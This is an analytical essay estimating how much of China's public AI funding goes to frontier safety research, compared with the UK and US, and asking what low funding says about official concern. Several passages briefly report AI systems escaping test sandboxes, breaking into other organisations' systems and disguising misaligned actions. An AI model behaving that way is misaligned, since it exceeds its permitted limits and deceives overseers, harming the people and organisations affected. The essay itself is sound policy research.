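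The target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) applies to the AI research budget of each large technology company and each public funder. The paper doesn't mention state investment funds or subsidies for using AI. It defines safety research broadly, including honesty, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against misuse. Counting only frontier AI safety research would therefore make a funder look further from the target than it is under the paper's definition.

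The proposal describes a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if the other two-thirds all went to capability, safety would get only half as much. The phrase makes more sense if another third goes to something else, such as applications. Safety and capability funding would then be equal, and safety's share of the two combined would be 50 percent.

Zhang Ya-Qin proposed a lower target, 10 percent of capital, only weeks after the paper, while Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, proposed at least a fifth of researchers, Sixth Tone reported. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also supported a minimum. All three were referring to companies, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, so the 10 percent was not a target for the state.

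A fifth of the researchers working on safety can also mean much less than a fifth of the money. For example, a company with 100 researchers who cost ¥1 million each and a computing bill of ¥400 million spends ¥500 million in total. If 20 of the researchers work on safety and use a tenth of the computing, safety gets ¥60 million, or 12 percent. Ant Group said in December 2023 that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, but outsiders can't check that figure or calculate what the work cost.

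Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model AI law that would give developers tax credits for safety and governance work. The state would then be paying for safety without awarding a grant, and the money would be hard to find in public records.

### The safety share of research grants

Among research grants, safety and capability funding can be compared within one year only for individual programmes. One in six projects (17 percent) in the National Natural Science Foundation's small generative AI programme was on alignment, while the megaproject's June 2026 call had no frontier safety projects. Neither result is a good guide to all grants.

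A wider estimate has to combine figures from different years. Applying CSET's 2018 shares to the foundation's 2023 budget gave ¥0.43–1.28 billion a year for AI grants. That total should already include safety projects, so it represents S + C, and the safety share is safety grants divided by that total.

Nobody has published a total for the foundation's safety grants. The low case counts only the planned ¥500,000 alignment grant. In the middle case, each of the 20 university groups on Concordia AI's list of key safety groups wins one ordinary grant a year, worth about ¥600,000. The high case assumes 50 such grants.

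| Case | Safety grants per year | All AI grants per year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ¥0.5 million | ¥1.28 billion | 0.04% |
| Middle | ¥12 million | ¥0.86 billion | 1.4% |
| High | ¥30 million | ¥0.43 billion | 7% |

The safety share depends far more on the number of safety grants than on the total for AI. With the total fixed at ¥0.86 billion, the three safety figures give shares from 0.06 to 3.5 percent, a factor of 60. The shares differ only by a factor of three, from 0.9 to 2.8 percent, when safety funding is fixed at ¥12 million and the three totals are used.

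The low case counts only named grants, so the true figure is almost certainly higher. The other two cases could be too high because the 2018 shares are out of date. If AI now gets 10 percent of the foundation's money, the middle case falls to 0.3 percent. A share of around 1 percent seems most plausible, but this estimate depends on a guess about how many safety projects the foundation supports.

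Reaching the proposed minimums would take a big change. A tenth of ¥0.86 billion is ¥86 million, or about 140 ordinary grants a year. A third is about ¥285 million, or 475 grants, roughly twice as many as all the ordinary AI grants the foundation awarded in 2018.

### The safety share across all channels

Adding investment funds and compute vouchers makes capability funding much larger and less certain. The table gives three estimates for one year.

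| Channel | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | ¥3.1 billion | ¥6.0 billion | ¥12.0 billion |
| Central state-owned companies' fund | ¥0.6 billion | ¥1.5 billion | ¥5.1 billion |
| Rest of the national chip fund | ¥0 | ¥0 | ¥28.4 billion |
| Compute vouchers | ¥0.5 billion | ¥1.0 billion | ¥1.6 billion |
| Natural Science Foundation's AI grants | ¥0.4 billion | ¥0.9 billion | ¥1.3 billion |
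| Total | ¥4.6 billion | ¥9.4 billion | ¥48.4 billion |

The smallest estimate uses the pace of the AI fund's known investments, while the middle one spreads the fund's capital over ten years and the largest spreads it over five. The central fund has ¥51 billion to invest over five years. The smallest estimate assumes that ¥3 billion of this goes to AI, the middle one a seventh, and the largest half. The chip fund has about ¥284 billion, excluding its contribution to the AI fund, and the largest estimate assumes that all of this supports AI over ten years.

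These totals mix research awards, money that funds have invested and money that cities have promised. They leave out the Beijing city fund, tax relief, cheap electricity and Shanghai AI Lab. They also leave out share purchases by state-owned companies, although China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek alone would nearly double the middle total for 2026.

The low case for safety again includes only the ¥500,000 grant. The middle case totals ¥47 million: ¥12 million in grants, ¥25 million for risk tests at Shanghai AI Lab and ¥10 million for testing at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. All three amounts are rough assumptions, since none of these bodies publishes the figure. The high case assumes that the state paid for all of the roughly 684 frontier safety papers China publishes a year, at ¥1 million each, for a total of ¥684 million.

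The lowest share comes from combining the smallest safety figure with the largest capability figure, and the highest share from doing the opposite.

| Case | Safety funding | Capability funding | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ¥0.5 million | ¥48.4 billion | 0.001% |
| Middle | ¥47 million | ¥9.4 billion | 0.5% |
| High | ¥684 million | ¥4.6 billion | 13% |

Safety funding is again the biggest source of uncertainty. Varying only the safety funding estimate from the middle case moves the share between 0.005 and 7 percent, while varying only the capability funding estimate moves it between 0.1 and 1 percent. The chip fund matters most on the capability side, because including all of it cuts the middle-case share from 0.5 to about 0.1 percent.

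The range is so wide that a single number would be misleading. Named grants alone give a minimum safety share close to zero, while the high case, even with generous assumptions, gives a share above a tenth but below a third. Public records therefore leave open the possibility that China meets the lower target of a tenth, although this looks unlikely.

Counting share purchases at full value also lowers the safety share. If only 10 percent of each purchase counts as support, capability funding in the middle case drops to about ¥2.7 billion and the safety share rises to 1.7 percent. That is close to the middle estimate for grants alone, which suggests that much of the gap between the two results comes from counting investments as gifts.

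With capability funding of ¥9.4 billion, a 10 percent safety share would require about ¥1.04 billion in safety funding, and a one-third share ¥4.7 billion. The illustrative programme of 1,000 researchers, at about ¥2 billion a year, would give a share of 18 percent.

Shanghai AI Lab could change the estimated national safety share more than any other single body could. If its budget is ¥5 billion a year, which is doubtful, and it spends a fifth of that on safety and the rest on building models, adding both amounts to the middle case would raise the share from 0.5 to about 7 percent. If it spends only 1 percent of that budget on safety, the share stays at about 0.5 percent.

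### How the UK and the US compare

The UK spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the US spends on its own government institute. The UK institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or roughly ¥620 million. It researches misuse, alignment and ways to control AI systems that don't behave as intended, so most of its work fits the definition of frontier AI safety research.

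The best available comparison is with UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder. It has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, for a safety share of about 14 percent.

This figure is a rough guide. Some of the £400 million pays for using AI in areas such as health care, and leaving that out would raise the share. But the calculation omits more than £1.5 billion of public computing to which the institute has priority access. Counting that computing as capability funding, spread over five years, would cut the share to about 9 percent.

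In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, without specifying how many years the money covers (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over four years, it would raise the share from 14 percent to 19 percent. If the institute spent it all in one year, the share would briefly reach 32 percent, almost the target Yao and colleagues proposed.

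A version of the *anquan* problem also arises in the British package. The $800 million in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) is about £600 million, but only a fifth of that goes to the institute. Another £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million goes to cyber defence. These could protect people from misuse of AI, but they aren't mainly research on making advanced models safe. Counting the whole package would overstate safety funding about fivefold.

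The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11 million, or about ¥77 million.

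For the same year, the White House requested $2.8 billion for federal AI research and development, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). That total includes NIST's AI work, so it represents S + C, and CAISI's share of it is 0.4 percent. Counting all of NIST's AI work as safety would raise the share to 2 percent, based on the $56 million in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), but would overstate safety funding, because NIST also works on ordinary measurement and standards.

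CAISI's budget leaves out safety research that other federal agencies fund, so the US share is probably higher than 0.4 percent. On the other hand, CAISI's job isn't only safety. Its plans for 2027 include promoting American AI abroad and analysing advanced Chinese models.

The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027, which would be about 1 percent of a $2.8 billion total. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". Obernolte proposed $100 million, which would have been less than 4 percent of the total, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and a temporary funding law runs out on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

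Planned US spending on capability is much larger. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. That is more than 40 times the request for CAISI.

| Country | Safety funding per year | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million for the AI Security Institute | £400 million a year from the main research funder | 14% |
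| US | $11 million for CAISI | $2.8 billion requested for federal AI research | 0.4% |
| China | ¥12 million in grants (assumed) | ¥0.86 billion in the foundation's AI grants (estimated) | 1.4% |

The first two rows use official figures, while the Chinese row depends on assumptions. The rows also cover different things, because the British and American institutes employ their own testers, whereas the Chinese figure leaves out CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. The difference between China and the US is therefore too small to be meaningful. The UK's lead would remain under most reasonable changes to the method.

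Safety also gets a low share of funding in countries other than China, but governments can choose to spend more. The UK spends about eight times as much on its institute as the US does, despite having a much smaller economy than the US or China.

The gap with the UK is clearest in grants for alignment research. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems act as intended. It has more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies supplied part of this, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the British state paid only half, its contribution would be about ¥126 million, or around 250 times the size of the one alignment grant that China's foundation named in its generative AI programme. China's ordinary grants almost certainly narrow that gap, but it would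 take around 200 of them to close it.

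## Whether low safety funding shows that official concern is not serious

A safety share of about half a percent, the middle estimate, has several possible explanations. Chinese officials may care little about severe AI risks, prefer rules to grants, believe that ordinary controls will work, or be waiting for a young research field to grow. Each explanation implies a different pattern of spending.

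### Spending as a sign of priorities

Elmgren and colleagues are sceptical, writing in October 2025 that frontier AI safety in China is "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". When the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test advanced models at home. The body that followed, CnAISDA, has no known budget, and Elmgren and colleagues call it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". They say the test of its influence is whether China moves from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

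Spending on safety is stronger evidence of concern than public warnings are, because a leader can warn about loss of control without giving anything up, while money spent on preventing it can't also buy chips. China set up a ¥60 billion AI fund, so it could clearly have afforded more than the one ¥500,000 alignment grant that its main science foundation named.

Others take the statements at face value. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that warns AI could cause human extinction, traces China's willingness to cooperate back to 2017. In 2023, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". This consistency is some evidence of sincerity. But most of the memo's examples are only statements, and even the firmest one, Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that AI should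 not control nuclear weapons, required no research funding.

Low safety funding is decent evidence that Chinese leaders rank safety below development, but much weaker evidence that they don't mean what they say about AI risks. Officials can worry about losing control of AI and still care more about growth, as most governments probably do. The US spends a similarly small share on its own AI safety institute. Low funding is even weaker evidence of insincerity if China deals with AI risks mainly by regulating companies.

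### Rules that companies pay for

Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, thinks China relies on regulation. In an October 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Chinese AI*, he described compulsory testing and registration that "looks like a licensing regime". He also said that local officials, investors and companies study the leadership's statements to learn its priorities, so a Politburo session can change what they do without a new budget line.

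Nathan Labenz, who conducted that interview, reached a similar view after visiting China in July 2026. His best example is from 2023, when regulators delayed the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while they wrote standards. Companies lost revenue, but the delay cost the treasury almost nothing. In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz also cites rules that stop delivery platforms from setting riders impossible deadlines. He takes this as evidence that Chinese regulators will reduce a technology company's profits when they see a reason to.

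Companies could easily spend more on registering their AI systems than the state spends on safety. Tse said that developers had registered more than 500 systems and versions in two years. If each registration cost ¥1 million in staff and computing, an invented but plausible figure, companies would have spent ¥500 million, about five times the middle estimate of state safety funding over two years.

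Testing also reaches more developers than grants could. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Whether testing counts as frontier safety policy depends on what the tests cover.

### What a developer must do before release

Tse, Labenz and China Media Project each describe parts of the process. Together, their accounts give these steps:

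1. The developer works out whether the rules apply. They cover chatbots and similar services that are open to the public. A model used only for internal research, or only between businesses, is exempt.
2. The developer filters and labels the training data as the national standard requires.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions in every language the service supports, covering the standard's 31 risks, and updates them at least once a month.
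4. It tests the model. Tse puts the pass mark at 96 percent acceptable answers.
5. It gives the provincial internet regulator access to the service. Officials run their own tests, and the developer may have to retrain the model several times before they are satisfied.
6. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, does its own review. If it approves, the service joins a public register and can launch.
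7. After the launch, the developer stays in contact with regulators, often weekly. Some new versions need a new registration and others get a lighter check, but Labenz couldn't find out how regulators decide.

Regulators do consider what is technically possible. Tse said that an early draft of the rules required almost perfectly truthful answers, and that regulators relaxed it after companies objected that no language model could meet that standard.

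The standard's minimum numbers of questions show where developers have to put their effort.

| Subject | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, other people's rights, reliability | 14 | 280 | 25% |
| Loss of control or help with weapons | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so developers can choose how to divide the other 870 among the 31 risks. The 400 questions on core values aren't all political, because that group also includes terrorism and pornography. The discrimination questions would look familiar to a Western tester. But a developer could pass without asking any questions about loss of control.

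The political part of the testing visibly affects models' answers. China Media Project asked three leading Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and defended government policy, while Alibaba's suggested some but also praised the government's work in the region. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 wouldn't assess Xi Jinping or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, although it assessed Donald Trump in detail.

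In August 2026 the same model, K3, got around the limits of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). K3 had evidently learned to avoid forbidden subjects more reliably than to stay within the limits of a test. Such failures also happen outside China. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

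The tests would need a different design to cover loss of control. A pass mark of 96 percent on 2,000 questions allows 80 unacceptable answers. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes says something offensive, but one escape by a powerful agent could be too many. The questions also test only a model's answers, and loss of control depends on how an agent acts over hours of work with real tools.

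Testing before a public launch may also come too late. Labenz points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked into other organisations' systems were unreleased. A Chinese model at the same stage would fall under the exemption for internal research.

Another gap is that China regulates services instead of the models behind them. Officials reason that the largest models need so much hardware that only a business can run them at scale, and the state can order that business to stop. Labenz finds this plausible inside China, but Chinese developers also publish model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, and Beijing can't recall copies downloaded abroad.

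CAICT's tests of 15 open coding models show how much risk can remain. Concordia AI reported that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Some of these models may never have needed registration, because they are tools for programmers.

Newer rules come closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk, The Straits Times reported. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would also require AI companies to report the mass production of malicious code, although Labenz didn't think it had taken effect.

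The regulator has used binding rules for more familiar harms. Geopolitechs observed that the regulator had "not rushed to issue new hard laws" after its rules on generative AI, and had kept its influence through yearly updates to a non-binding framework. In April 2026, however, it issued a binding regulation on AI companions. The final version was softer than the draft overall but stricter on protecting children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

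Tse is right that a count of grants misses one of the main ways China governs AI. So far, though, the compulsory tests mostly check what chatbots say. Adding tests for loss of control would cost the state very little, because companies would pay for most of them, so a shortage of public money can't explain why they are missing. A better justification is that nobody has a mature test for loss of control yet.

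### Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

If companies are supposed to pay for safety, it matters whether they keep their promises. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was "patchy" worldwide. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that is part of CAICT.

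The reader who disputed their article cited disclosures from July 2025 in which DeepSeek and other major companies described how they had carried out the December commitments, and linked to a CAICT web page.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different promises. The July 2025 disclosures concern the December commitments. The article's harshest criticism is about Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and Labenz reported that the Chinese frameworks were still missing in mid-2026. The disclosures are still evidence against any claim that Chinese companies forgot their promises once they had signed.

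The companies' disclosures are still self-reported. A company could truthfully report that it has a safety team and attacks its own models to find weaknesses, without saying what danger would make it stop a release. Those tests could also have looked mainly for banned content. The December pledge and the national standard both include adversarial testing, and the standard puts political content first.

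Chinese developers have disclosed more in other ways. Labenz found that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations, though not for every model. Concordia AI noted a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Western companies have weakened their promises too. Labenz points out that Anthropic has dropped many of the firm commitments in its safety policy.

These promises are poor evidence of what officials want. CAICT collected the pledges and reports, which takes few resources, and companies face no known penalty for breaking their promises. Requiring companies to publish risk frameworks and let outsiders check them would be a stronger sign of official concern. China's standards already allow developers to commission outside assessments, according to The Straits Times, but do not place independent monitors inside companies.

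### Officials who think AI is governable

Some observers think officials take AI risks seriously but believe ordinary government can handle them. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials with this view would pay for cybersecurity, monitoring and emergency teams, but would see little need for a large research programme on aligning AI that is more capable than people.

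Their own words often fit this account. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a "comprehensive security barrier", as Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, reported. Chen warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which is a fear of foreign attackers more than of China's own AI escaping control. The same month, the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow AI development as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

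CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a medium-low priority follows similar logic. Its November 2025 report also acknowledged that Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. Public opinion may support the official view. Tse described a survey, taken after ChatGPT appeared, in which Chinese respondents thought that advanced AI could threaten human existence but that people could largely control the risk.

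Official documents also contain warnings that are hard to reconcile with this confidence. China's first AI safety framework, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The second framework added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

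The remedies are much more conventional than the warnings. TC260 devotes an appendix of its 2026 framework to managing the risks of agents and proposes a "flexible, dynamic and controllable" regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new products under supervision. In its earlier framework, TC260 recognised that criminals could misuse open models but proposed only to strengthen the assessment of security flaws, a response Singer and colleagues found "unsatisfying".

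Officials can reasonably trust ordinary controls for a chatbot that the state can order offline, but less so for systems that hide what they are doing. According to Concordia AI, Chinese researchers have documented agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguised misaligned actions as legitimate. A monitoring centre can respond only to behaviour it detects, so officials who want AI to stay governable still need research on deception.

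The foreign ministry's remark is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese state media called the same proposal a "Cold War playbook", so the ministry may have been rejecting what it saw as a rival's plan to hold China back, regardless of how seriously it took the danger.

### A young field that is growing

A more hopeful explanation is that governments usually fund a research field after it has formed, so growth matters more than the current level. The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* found that the relevance and quality of Chinese technical work on frontier safety had "increased substantially". The number of papers has almost quadrupled since then. Labenz estimates that Chinese models are about nine months behind the leading American ones, and he expects Chinese safety standards to rise as those models reach the same dangerous abilities.

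Tse offers a precedent from environmental policy. Chinese local officials competed for years to raise economic output. The leadership then added environmental goals to their performance assessments, and air quality in Beijing improved. A similar change could make mayors' promotions depend partly on AI safety.

There is little sign yet of local innovation that addresses severe risks from advanced models. When Labenz asked for local innovations in AI safety, Tse mentioned test zones for self-driving cars and a Shanghai effort to label AI-generated content. Both are useful, but neither addresses those risks.

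The number of safety papers published each month rose from about 15 to 57 in two years, or about 95 percent a year. If safety funding grew that fast from the middle estimate of ¥47 million while capability funding stayed at ¥9.4 billion, a rough calculation puts the safety share at 10 percent in a little under five years. If capability funding grew by 30 percent a year, reaching that share would take seven to eight years.

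Safety papers are an unreliable guide to public funding because professors can switch to safety research without a new grant. More research also hasn't improved every kind of safety. By Concordia AI's measure, safety against loss of control was stagnating in May 2026.

The newness of AI safety research is a weaker excuse for low funding than it was in 2023. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November of that year, when the field was also new there. China's science foundation listed alignment as a grant topic the next month, so its officials already knew about the subject.

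### Cheap research and expensive chips

A small safety share might not mean neglect if safety research costs less than building AI. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, while a safety team may mostly need skilled people and access to existing models. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) treats ByteDance's new safety department as a major investment, although the department is recruiting only ten researchers.

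Safety's share of funding can fall while safety spending grows. Suppose a laboratory spends ¥1 billion on training models and ¥50 million on safety, which is 4.8 percent of the total. The next year it triples its training budget to ¥3 billion and raises safety spending to ¥75 million. It now spends 50 percent more on safety, but safety's share has dropped to 2.4 percent.

Safety research costs less than capability development, which is a good objection to comparing safety grants with the cost of data centres. The objection is much less convincing for research grants alone, because safety and capability grants both pay mostly for staff, students and moderate amounts of computing. The most plausible estimate of safety's share of those grants is still only about 1 percent.

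Some safety research is also expensive. Testing an agent on tasks that last for days takes a lot of computing power, as does retraining a large model to see whether a safety method works. ByteDance has promised its safety team resources comparable to those of the teams that build its leading models, which suggests that the work needs more than ten people's salaries.

The low cost of safety research also makes a lack of funding harder to excuse. At ¥1 million per researcher, the middle estimate of ¥47 million would pay about 47 people for a year, with nothing left for computing. China could employ 20 times as many for less than ¥1 billion. The number of people working full time on loss of control would be a fairer measure of effort than safety's share of funding, because chip prices wouldn't affect it, but no Chinese public body publishes that number.

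### Where the explanations predict different budgets

All four explanations are compatible with a small safety share today, but they differ on where new money should go.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is a low priority | Funding stays small after new warnings, while money for development keeps growing | Mostly fits, but few budgets written since Xi's July 2026 speech are public |
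| China relies on rules | Compulsory tests expand to cover severe risks, and companies spend more | Mixed: agent guidelines and a ByteDance safety team, but the same 31 risks |
| Officials see AI as governable | Money goes to cybersecurity, monitoring and emergencies, with little for alignment | Activity fits well, but no sums are public |
| The field is young | Named safety grants grow along with the number of papers | Papers have grown, but named alignment grants have not |

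The idea that officials see AI as governable fits the record best, because it explains both the low funding and which kinds of safety work are missing. State bodies reacted within weeks when the agent program OpenClaw spread in early 2026, and CAICT has tested coding models in detail, but alignment research has received much less visible support. If political speech were the only AI risk officials cared about, they would have had little reason to work on agents and cyberattacks.

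The sceptics' explanation fits most of the same facts. Cybersecurity protects the economy and the state today, so a government that gave loss of control a low priority would fund cybersecurity anyway. Xi has repeatedly asked for monitoring and early warning, and the budget for them would help show which explanation is right. If officials think they can govern AI by these means, they should pay for a capable system with its own staff. If they give the danger a low priority, they may only add AI to the duties of existing emergency teams. China's response to OpenClaw looked more like the second case, since nobody announced new money for it, but OpenClaw was mostly an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

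The claim that funding is merely late has the least support. The foundation's only separate alignment topic dates from December 2023, and it has not been followed by a larger one, even though papers have multiplied since. However, ordinary grants that no call mentions could have grown in the meantime.

The foundation's 2027 guide for applicants should soon provide more evidence, since it will be the first annual guide since Xi spoke about preventing loss of control at the World AI Conference. A programme of, say, ¥100 million for alignment and control would be strong evidence that funding had only lagged behind official concern. If new money went only to agent security and monitoring, that would support the view that officials consider AI governable. Tse's case would become much stronger if the regulator required developers to test for loss of control before release, even if the guide offered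 no funding for alignment.
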